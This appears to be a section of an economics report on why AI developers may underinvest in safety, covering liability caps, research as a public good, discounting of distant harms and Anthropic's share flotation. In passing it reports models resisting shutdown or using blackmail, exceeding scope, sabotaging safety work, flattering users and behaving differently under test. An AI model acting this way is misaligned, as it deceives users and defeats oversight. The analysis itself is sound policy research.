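The industry did much more after that accident. Operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, which now requires membership of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout credits this system with a large improvement in safety, though the system also relied on a federal regulator that could revoke licences. Since 1975, operators had faced the threat of sharing another plant's losses, but that had not been enough to make them organise. AI developers might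 likewise not organise until they have an accident.

### Would a government backstop raise or lower care?

Some in the AI industry want the government to promise to pay losses above what insurers can cover. Such a promise would help victims whatever its terms, but its effect on safety would depend on what developers have to give in return. The table applies the worked example to a developer worth $1 trillion, with a possible loss of $10 trillion.

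| Arrangement | Safety spending | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liable for everything it owns, no insurance | $2.3 billion | 0.1% |
| The same, plus $20 billion of perfectly priced cover | $2.32 billion | 0.098% |
| Liability capped at $20 billion, free backstop above it | zero | 1% |
| $20 billion of cover, plus a backstop that charges for the expected loss above it | $4.6 billion | 0.01% |

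A cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act would therefore remove the financial incentive that liability now provides. Opponents of a liability shield for developers argue similarly in Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* that the prospect of being sued makes companies manage their risks. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little damage, because beyond a certain level extra liability hardly changes how careful companies are. But extra liability does make a difference in the worked example, where a $1 trillion company spends $2.3 billion more than one whose losses stop at $20 billion.

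If the backstop charges for the risk, it works like a Pigouvian tax. The developer would owe about $100 billion if it did no safety work, and about $1 billion if it spent the optimal amount. The developer would pay before any harm occurred, so the charge could cover losses far too large for a court to collect. The government would not have to estimate the risk exactly. If the government charged only half the true expected loss, the developer would still spend $3.9 billion on safety.

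Lowering the charge when a developer becomes safer matters more. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, which careful and reckless companies pay at the same rate. Trout considers this the worst arrangement for moral hazard, acceptable only alongside strict regulation. A government that could not measure an AI developer's safety would end up with a similarly uniform charge. Trout suggests prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as one way to set the charge, but says they need considerable work first.

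Refusing to create a government backstop might not preserve developers' incentive to be careful either. If AI companies become essential to the economy or to national security, the government may rescue them after a disaster, whatever it said beforehand. Developers that expect a rescue effectively have a backstop without paying for it.

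## Which safety research pays its developer and which does not

A developer that pays for a new safety method often cannot stop its rivals from using it. Liability and insurance affect what an accident costs the developer that causes it, but they do not solve this problem. A published research result is a standard example of what economists call a public good, which is something many people can use at once and nobody can easily stop others from using.

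### Research as a public good

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that profit-seeking companies would spend too little on basic science. Its results are often useful in industries where the funder does no business, so the funder collects only part of their value. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot tell what a secret is worth until they hear it, and by then they have no reason to pay. A strong patent would help, but its owner would charge for knowledge that costs nothing to share, so some people who could use it would go without. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for the most basic research.

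Paul Samuelson had worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should buy. Because everyone uses the same unit, society should add up what one more unit is worth to each user, and keep buying until that sum falls to the cost of the unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A user who buys alone stops earlier, when their own marginal benefit (MB) equals the marginal cost (MC).

Suppose a method for catching deceptive AI models costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. The method would save them $200 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, so none does.

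Three of the five developers could split the cost at about $33 million each and still gain, since the method would save each of them $40 million. But each would rather be one of the two that pay nothing, so the agreement will last only if all three believe the project would fail without them. Keeping the method secret would not help a developer that paid for it alone, because it would still save only $40 million. If the method cost $30 million, any of the five would gain by paying for it alone, even though the other four would get it free.

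The example so far counts only the developers' own losses. Suppose the method cost $300 million and also spared the public $1 billion of expected harm. It would be well worth its cost, but the five developers would turn it down even if they acted together.

Both problems appear in the earlier model. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of five developers $200 billion, or 2% of the $10 trillion loss, whichever of them caused it. Suppose also that all five can use any safety research that one of them funds. Acting separately, they would spend about $0.7 billion in total, because beyond that amount another dollar of research would save each developer less than a dollar. If they decided together, they would consider their combined share of the loss, which is 10%, and spend $2.3 billion. The social optimum is $4.6 billion, so perfect cooperation among developers would close less than half of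 the gap.

### Spillovers and fixed costs

Trout uses similar reasoning to argue that AI developers underfund exploratory safety research. Part of his argument is about spillovers, or benefits that reach other companies. Economists consistently find that intangible assets such as algorithms produce more spillovers than other assets, and AI safety research produces mostly ideas and code.

He also points out that much of this research is a fixed cost, which a developer pays up front regardless of how much it later sells. Fixed costs would be a problem even if ideas never leaked. In the example, suppose that a developer's savings are proportional to its market share. A monopolist would spend $100 million on the method because it would save the full $200 million. Two equal rivals that kept their research secret would each save $100 million and only break even. Five would each save $40 million,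 so they would not develop the method. If all five did, they would spend $500 million in total for $200 million of benefit.

Competition can also encourage spending on safety, because a safer company may win customers who can easily switch. In some economic models, companies spend more on safety than it is worth. Spillovers weaken the incentive to be safer, because rivals copy the improvement. It also depends on customers being the ones at risk. When the victims are not customers, there is little evidence on whether competition makes companies more or less careful. Trout cites a 1986 study that found more pollution control in more concentrated industries, and later work that contradicted it.

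Trout thinks these problems affect only some safety research. He accepts that developers have refined human-feedback training extensively. He is concerned about work that may need scientific breakthroughs, such as building AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees. He strongly suspects that developers undersupply this work, but he has no measurement of the shortfall. Public grants are the usual remedy. The mutual insurer he proposes could also pay for some of this research, though he expects the insurer to neglect speculative ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' existing products.

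### Who gets the benefit

Research on learning from human feedback pays its developer well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, so any company could copy it. Developers still spent heavily on refining it because it made their own chatbots follow instructions and give answers that people liked.

Developers can profit from some work on robustness, which makes models harder to trick or misuse. A company that lets an AI agent read its email will pay for a model that ignores malicious instructions hidden in messages. But a terrorist who asks a model for help will not pay for its refusal, and most of the people the refusal protects are not customers. The developer benefits from such refusals mainly through fewer lawsuits and a better reputation. Safeguards can also reduce its sales, because they sometimes block legitimate requests.

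Research on failures that would appear only in future, more capable systems pays its developer least. These failures do not affect customers today, and a rival might be the first to build a system that has them. A method for supervising AI systems much more intelligent than people could be extremely valuable to the world and still add nothing to this year's revenue.

Some of these future problems are starting to affect developers now, though. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems. The developer would be harmed first, which gives it a selfish reason to pay for research on detecting sabotage.

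### Does the market reward safety?

Some developers argue that safety helps sell their models. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said businesses want models they can easily control and understand. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said fell short on staying within scope and authorisation. An agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says safety failures could cost investors through legal liability, higher security costs and lost trust among business customers.

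A reputation for safety can also attract staff. The State of AI reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety but resigned in September. He said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

Rolfes has suggested that the largest developers could use a reputation for safety to keep out smaller rivals. But buyers see a company's reputation more easily than the research behind it, and Trout notes that business customers may struggle to foresee the consequences of deploying an AI system widely. A developer can therefore win customers by looking careful, but may gain little more from safety work that customers cannot see.

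Developers also publish a lot of safety research, even though this shares the benefits with rivals. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it publishes its practices, hires the best alignment researchers and hopes that rivals copy what works. Publishing can earn goodwill, and a developer gains if its rivals are less likely to have an accident that discredits the whole industry. But once rivals have copied a method, it no longer gives the developer that paid for it a commercial advantage. Readers also can't learn from published papers about the projects that nobody funded.

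In a draft prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed for Reuters in September 2026, Anthropic called building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI "a collective responsibility" and said it believed "the market will reward it". But it also told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It described the work as "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety.

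Customers can often tell whether a model is reliable, so the market may well reward reliability. Returns are harder to predict for research whose benefits customers cannot see.

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a shortage of cash probably did not limit its funds. But he also puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

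Anthropic can also choose to fund safety work that loses money. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. That duty does not set a minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays how willing the company is to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic's funding of a type of research is weak evidence that the research is profitable.

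### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Some safety research pays because it also makes AI more capable. Suppose two projects cost $100 million each. Project A cuts the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% and produces nothing to sell. Project B cuts the risk only to 0.95%, but improves the product enough to earn $300 million. Project A prevents $10 billion of expected loss and Project B $5 billion. A developer that bears 1% of the loss would still choose Project B, because Project B is worth $350 million to the developer and Project A is worth only $100 million, which just covers its cost.

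Project B's improvements might also lead to dangerous systems sooner. If that added 0.06 percentage points of risk, the project would make the world slightly less safe overall.

Anthropic argues that it cannot fully separate safety from capability, and that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* identifies this as the central paradox of the company's vision. The argument has some merit, since some failures appear only in capable models and researchers need such models to study them. Developers will also adopt a safety method without pressure from regulators if it improves the product, but they may leave it unused if it makes models slower or less useful. Still, the argument is convenient for a company that sells powerful models, so it would help to measure safety gains separately from capability gains.

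### The safetywashing study and what came after

Ren and colleagues tried to do this in the 2024 experiment described earlier. Their figures are rank correlations, where 100% means that the models rank in the same order on a safety test as on the capability score, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They counted anything below 40% as low.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
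| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33% |
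| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but flattered users more, so reducing sycophancy would take deliberate work. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting its score on one part of a bias test as a safety result, even though scores on that part had a 77% correlation with capability.

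The correlations do not prove that capability caused the better scores, because companies that trained more capable models may also have done more safety training. The results could also depend on the choice of measure. When Ren and colleagues tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy, one common measure had a 20% correlation with accuracy and another had 96%. The models they tested, such as Llama 3 70B, are now far behind the best ones.

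Later studies also found mixed results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of the tests, R-Judge, models must spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 71% under one scoring method and 16% under another. The second figure had been 85% when they had tested only nine models, so small comparisons of this kind can mislead. On R-Judge's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

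Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44%. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent-safety tests, reports preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. Adding safety instructions to the prompt is easy, but it typically reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10%.

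*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI agents' failures, found that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict. This suggests that safety spending can produce improvements that capability research would not.

Even a perfect test of a model's behaviour would not establish how dangerous the model is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

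Published safety tests are public goods too. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who had built safety benchmarks were unsure whether anyone was using them, and some doubted that published benchmarks were meaningful. Companies also run safety evaluations without benchmarks, and if they keep those methods private, outsiders cannot use them to check another company's claims.

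## How delay weakens the incentive to prevent harm

The calculations so far have assumed that a catastrophe would happen as soon as a developer had decided how much to spend on safety. It might instead happen years later, and delay can weaken the incentive to prevent it in four ways. People give less weight to losses that are further in the future. Some of the decision-makers will have left their jobs by then. Some of the victims are too young to bargain or vote, or have not been born yet. In the meantime, nobody can easily tell whether a precaution is working.

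Bengio and colleagues give delay as one reason companies may invest too little in safety, but do not estimate the size of its effect. Their 2026 edition adds material on time lags, mostly about governments. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. They also found limited evidence on whether AI companies' risk management works in the real world, partly because incident reporting is patchy. Estimates of how much delay matters therefore have to rely on models and on experience with other dangers.

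### Discounting a future loss

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future cost or benefit shrinks when compared with one today. At a discount rate of r, a loss of X that arrives in T years has a present value of

PV = X / (1 + r)^T

Suppose a company discounts future losses at 12%, roughly what investors might demand from a risky business, and society discounts them at 2%. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that bears 5% of a $10 trillion loss, with p0 = 1% and k = $1 billion. The formulas are the same as before, except that L is replaced by its present value.

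| Years until the harm | Weight at 12% | Weight at 2% | Developer's safety spending | Social optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | $1.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 3 | 71% | 94% | $1.3 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 6 | 51% | 89% | $0.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 10 | 32% | 82% | $0.5 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 20 | 10% | 67% | zero | $4.2 billion |

Each extra year of delay cuts the developer's spending by about $113 million but cuts the socially optimal amount by only about $20 million. Once the harm is more than 14 years away, the developer spends nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar in today's money.

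If the harm would come soon, though, discounting explains little of the underinvestment. With a three-year delay, the developer spends about $3.3 billion too little, and $3 billion of that shortfall would exist even with no delay, because other people bear 95% of the loss.

Many forecasts put powerful AI fairly close. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collected estimates of when AI will do every economically valuable task better than people, and these ranged from 2027 to 2047. The median forecast on Metaculus was 2032 as of April 2026. But the harm could come later than the technology. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI system that starts out with good goals and later resists correction, so that disaster comes decades after it takes charge. Discounting would still matter a great deal for a disaster that far away.

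The 12% rate is also debatable because it includes a reward for taking risks, and uncertain profits are a poor reason to discount a future bill for damages. At 5%, the developer would still spend about $0.6 billion to prevent a harm 20 years away. But individuals can be far more impatient than companies. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults' average discount rate was about 33% a year, though the estimates varied enormously. At that rate, a harm three years away counts for less than half as much as an immediate one. If executives' personal impatience drives their decisions, discounting could matter even over short periods.

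### The dispute over society's rate

Economists usually build up the social discount rate from a formula that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey's work in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is how much less welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

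Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus preferred a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and a g of about 2%, which gives 5.5%. A dollar of climate damage a century away is worth about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and less than half a cent at Nordhaus's. This difference was a large part of why Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions while Nordhaus favoured a gradual start.

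Stern's argument was ethical. Ramsey had called it "ethically indefensible" to value later welfare less, and Stern accepted a small δ only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people demand on their investments. Otherwise society would put money into projects earning 1.4% when it could earn several times as much elsewhere and leave its descendants richer. His argument is much weaker when the risk is extinction, because there would be no descendants to receive the returns.

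Economists now disagree less about the rate. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting for a paper published in 2018. The median recommended rate was 2%, and the great majority found some rate between 1% and 3% acceptable.

The dispute over the discount rate matters much less for AI than it did for climate change. If the harm is three years away, the social optimum in the worked example is $4.6 billion at Stern's rate and $4.4 billion at Nordhaus's. If it is 20 years away, the figures are $4.3 billion and $3.5 billion. Growiec and Prettner's 2026 paper shows the same pattern in a different model. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% cut the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid certain extinction in 100 years from 92% to 27%. The share worth giving up to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction fell only from 87%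 to 81%.

Growth that fast would raise r sharply through the ηg term. But that term applies to money, and a future death is no less bad because the survivors are rich. If the value people place on their own lives rises in line with their incomes, and η is 1, the two effects of growth cancel out and future deaths are discounted only at δ.

### Does the threat of extinction make people impatient?

Stern's δ of 0.1% represented a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, or about 10% over a century. On this reasoning, someone who thinks extinction is more likely should discount the future more heavily. Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces people's incentive to prevent it.

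Let M be the yearly chance of human extinction and m the yearly chance that a given person dies of something else. A selfish person multiplies the value of each further year by (1 − M)(1 − m), so the two dangers count equally. A person who cares about their descendants as much as themselves multiplies by only 1 − M if the population is stable, because births make up for individual deaths but can't make up for extinction. Growiec and Prettner also try a version in which people care about spreading their genes. Because a child carries only half of a parent's genes, m still counts in part, but M counts in full in every version.

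If people came to believe that M was 5% instead of 0.1%, the weight they gave to benefits 20 years away would fall from 98% to 36%. They would be less willing to pay for almost anything with distant benefits, including slow research on preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner worry that convincing the public of the danger could therefore backfire.

This conclusion is too strong for prevention that works quickly. A higher risk makes the future worth less, but it also means prevention can remove more risk. Suppose a project would immediately and permanently halve the yearly risk, and society discounts at 2% for other reasons. At a yearly risk of M, the expected future is worth roughly 1/(0.02 + M) years like today's.

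| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future without the project | Value with the risk halved | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 47.6 years | 48.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 1% | 33.3 years | 40.0 years | 6.7 years |
| 3% | 20.0 years | 28.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 8.3 years | 3.8 years |

The incentive to halve the risk grows as the risk rises to about 3% a year, then shrinks. So greater danger weakens the incentive mainly when the danger is already very high, when the project takes many years to work, or when it addresses only one of several large dangers.

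Growiec and Prettner make an exception for projects that people believe will lower the risk of extinction, because that belief also makes people more patient. The effect on safety research would then depend on how much confidence people have in it. Their paper is purely theoretical and has no data on whether people who fear extinction plan less for the future. If many did, they would save less and interest rates should rise, which gives economists one way to look for such beliefs.

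### Decision-makers who will have left

The typical chief executive of a large American company stays in the job for about five years. An executive with a 10% chance of leaving each year has a 73% chance of still being in charge after three years and a 12% chance after 20. An executive who cared only about disasters during their own tenure would multiply future losses by these probabilities, on top of the company's ordinary discounting.

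The share price could correct for this if investors realised that an executive was neglecting safety. They would sell, and the executive's own shares would lose value long before any disaster. But investors can see this year's profit much more easily than a rise in catastrophic risk, so cutting safety research might well push the price up.

There is decent evidence that managers give up long-term value for short-term results. In a survey of about 400 financial executives, published in 2005 by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, around 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in 2017 that research spending grew more slowly when chief executives could soon sell more of their shares and options. Executives had usually received them years earlier, so the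 timing probably did not reflect a sudden lack of good projects.

The economist Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism does much damage overall. He pointed out in 2018 that American companies had stayed very profitable through decades of warnings about it, and that investors had paid high prices for young companies whose profits lay far in the future. AI developers fit his picture well. Anthropic's commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute make sense only if its investors are prepared to wait. Founders also still run several developers, and they tend to stay longer and own more shares than hired managers.

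However, investors who are patient with spending on compute may not be as patient with safety research. If the compute pays off, they will eventually see the revenue in the accounts, but the accounts will not show that safety research prevented a catastrophe.

### Victims who cannot yet bargain or vote

About 130 million babies are born each year, so more than a quarter of the people who will be alive in 20 years have not been born yet. For a harm three years away, the share is only about 5%. Many other potential victims are children, who cannot vote, sue on their own or buy from a more careful company.

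As the expected date of a catastrophe gets closer, adults who can speak for themselves make up more of the potential victims. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and those generations have no say, however close the date is. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing is a loss to them. The earlier calculations leave out this possible loss because they include only the lives of people who would die.

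Parents and grandparents can act on behalf of the young, as Growiec and Prettner's model of a family assumes they do. Some governments have also tried to give future people a representative. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations to them but cannot overrule them.

People who can vote do not always use their votes to demand prevention. In a 2009 study of American disaster spending, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

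### When a precaution works, nothing happens

In the worked example, spending the optimal $4.6 billion on safety instead of nothing raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 99.99%. Because catastrophe would almost certainly not occur in either case, a board that paid for safety would have little to show for the money, and cutting the budget would probably look wise.

Near misses might warn people before a disaster happens, but people often draw the wrong lesson from them. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008, people judged the manager of a fictional space mission. They rated the manager far higher when the mission survived by luck than when it failed, even though the manager had made the same decisions. Similarly, before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster,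 and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In later experiments, Tinsley and Dillon found that people took more care if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less if they saw it as one that their defences had prevented.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) doubts that smaller AI disasters would slow developers down, because the prize for finishing first would be as large as before. The argument relies on a model in which the winner takes nearly everything, so it is less persuasive if second place is also valuable.

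Funding for pandemic preparedness can fall even after real disasters. The US government gave states and cities about $940 million for public health emergencies in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. By 2020 the yearly amount had fallen to about $675 million, before allowing for inflation. Funding for a parallel hospital programme fell by nearly half between 2004 and 2020. Public health experts describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which outbreaks such as the 2009 flu and Ebola bring extra money only for a while.

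Covid-19 killed millions of people but did not lead to enough lasting funding for pandemic preparedness. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help fill the gap, raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

Governments do sometimes act early against delayed harm. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although much of the resulting skin cancer would have appeared decades later. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, industry could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and American officials calculated that the cuts would pay off for the United States even if it acted alone. There is no evidence of AI risk as clear as the ozone hole.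 Safety tests might one day provide it, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

### Whether to wait and learn

Delay may also have an advantage, because it gives people time to find out how dangerous AI is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use this idea to argue for adopting AI slowly. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it will take 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that one is still coming, and after 20 years it has fallen to about 8%.

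If the disaster strikes, half of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back, and each suffers damage worth one to five times its output. Adoption should therefore start in the industries where the potential damage is smallest and expand as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because its potential for damage grows with its abilities. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short wait sacrifices relatively little. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast.

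In this model, society learns at the same speed regardless of how many industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that society discovers harms only through real use, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion when society can reverse its decision.

Suppose AI would bring $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and would also do $4 billion of damage in each. Using it in the first period has an expected loss of $0.2 billion, but society then learns whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, the option to continue if AI is safe is worth 0.9 × 70% × $1 billion, or $0.63 billion, so trying AI is worth $0.43 billion. If society could not stop, full adoption would have an expected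 loss of $0.38 billion. Gans finds that when decisions are irreversible, an optimistic government should slow down to learn, while a moderately pessimistic one might still allow limited use.

Bengio and colleagues describe a study that supports Gans's assumption for some harms. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet the warmer models scored about as well as more reliable ones on standard tests, so laboratory testing alone could have missed the problem.

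Gans mainly considers harms from which society can recover, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for faster adoption does not apply to extinction or a permanent loss of control, because there would be no later chance to use what was learned. Real use could still reveal warning signs of such a disaster, but they would help only if they appeared while people could still stop it.

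Waiting alone may reveal very little about a danger that only a more capable system would pose. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous. If a laboratory test catches half of all dangerous systems, a clean result lowers the chance to 11%. If the test catches 90%, a clean result lowers it to about 2%. Developing the better test is safety research, so a pause would achieve much less if nobody paid for that research.

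*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a compromise between delaying a new algorithm and releasing it immediately. A regulator would decide whether the algorithm can go straight to the public or first needs a trial in a controlled setting, and would use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. For catastrophic risks, this would work only if the trial could reveal the danger and the system could not escape control during it.

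## What share prices and interest rates can show

Investors who expect a developer to cause a disaster that they would survive may sell its shares to avoid losses, and the fall in price can serve as a warning to its executives long before any harm occurs. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to spend the money saved by selling.

### Why extinction barely affects share prices

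Suppose that in ten years a developer's share will be worth $200 and a government bond $100 if people survive, and that both will be worthless if they do not. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 50% will pay about half as much for each as an investor who rules it out, but both investors will consider the share worth twice as much as the bond. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that, in general, the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in outcomes where money still has value.

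Short selling does not avoid the problem. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. In the case of extinction, this makes money only if other investors become worried and sell before the disaster, because no one would be alive to collect a profit afterwards.

This removes a pressure that might otherwise make developers careful. If one developer's recklessness raises the chance of extinction by a percentage point, every long-term asset in the world loses a little value, but the developer's shares need not fall any further than a supermarket's. Directors who compare their share price with the rest of the market would see no penalty.

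High prices for AI shares do not show that investors are unworried. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives several reasons why such prices are hard to interpret. The company that builds the most powerful AI might be privately owned, might be nationalised, or might have promised to give its profits away. And if AI made the economy grow much faster, interest rates would rise, which would reduce the present value of all future profits.

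Some investors may buy AI shares as insurance against AI making them poorer. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) used AI agents to develop a model in which a sudden AI advance raises total consumption by 50% but cuts the typical household's by 25%. Households buy AI shares because the shares do well when this happens. If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares trade at about twice the price of other shares per dollar of dividends. The premium is smaller if these advances are more likely to cause extinction, because households can benefit from the shares only if they survive.

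### Disasters that investors survive

When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, fell by about 12% that day. The other main contractors' shares fell far less, even though the official inquiry did not blame the boosters until months later. Chow and colleagues also cite a study finding that, during the Cuban missile crisis, shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba.

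Suppose investors learn that a developer worth $1 trillion has a 5% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it but not destroy society. Its shares should fall by about 5%, or $50 billion, so its owners would gain from any precaution that removed the danger and cost less than that. But because of limited liability, the fall would be the same whether the accident did $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion.

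An event study compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected from the wider market's movement. Nobody appears to have published one on the safety incidents and resignations of 2026, and it would be difficult to do. Anthropic's shares did not trade until November, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* reported that OpenAI's chief executive had signalled that the company would not go ahead with its own listing. Alphabet and Meta have had incidents too, but most of their value comes from other businesses. Even a clear fall in a share price might reflect expected regulation or lost customers rather than a change in beliefs about catastrophe.

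Ordinary business news can easily hide an effect of this size. In one week of October, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell 5.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). Investors worried about slowing revenue growth at Anthropic and falling debt prices at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

### Anthropic's flotation

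Anthropic's prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a serious accident at any developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry.

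CBS News highlighted warnings that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, and that a model helping to build its successor could pass on hard-to-detect flaws. More familiar risks included that Anthropic might not get enough compute, and that two customers without long-term contracts had supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose such risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. But anyone who read the prospectus had at least heard of the danger.

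Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed 17% higher on 19 November, their first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That rise is ordinary for an American IPO. Ritter puts the average first-day rise since 1980 at a little under 19%, largely because banks tend to set the offer price low. The warnings had also been public for weeks, so they could not have been news to the investors who bought at the offer price or to those who bought from them.

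The share price shows that investors expected large profits in the outcomes where they survive. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 20% could still have considered the shares a good purchase, since nothing else they could have bought would be worth more to them if everyone died. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was how "model misbehavior" would affect AI companies' ability to scale.

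David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that he saw a governance problem in Anthropic seeking investors' money for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. If share prices do not reflect the risk of extinction, the stock market will not solve that problem.

### The interest-rate argument

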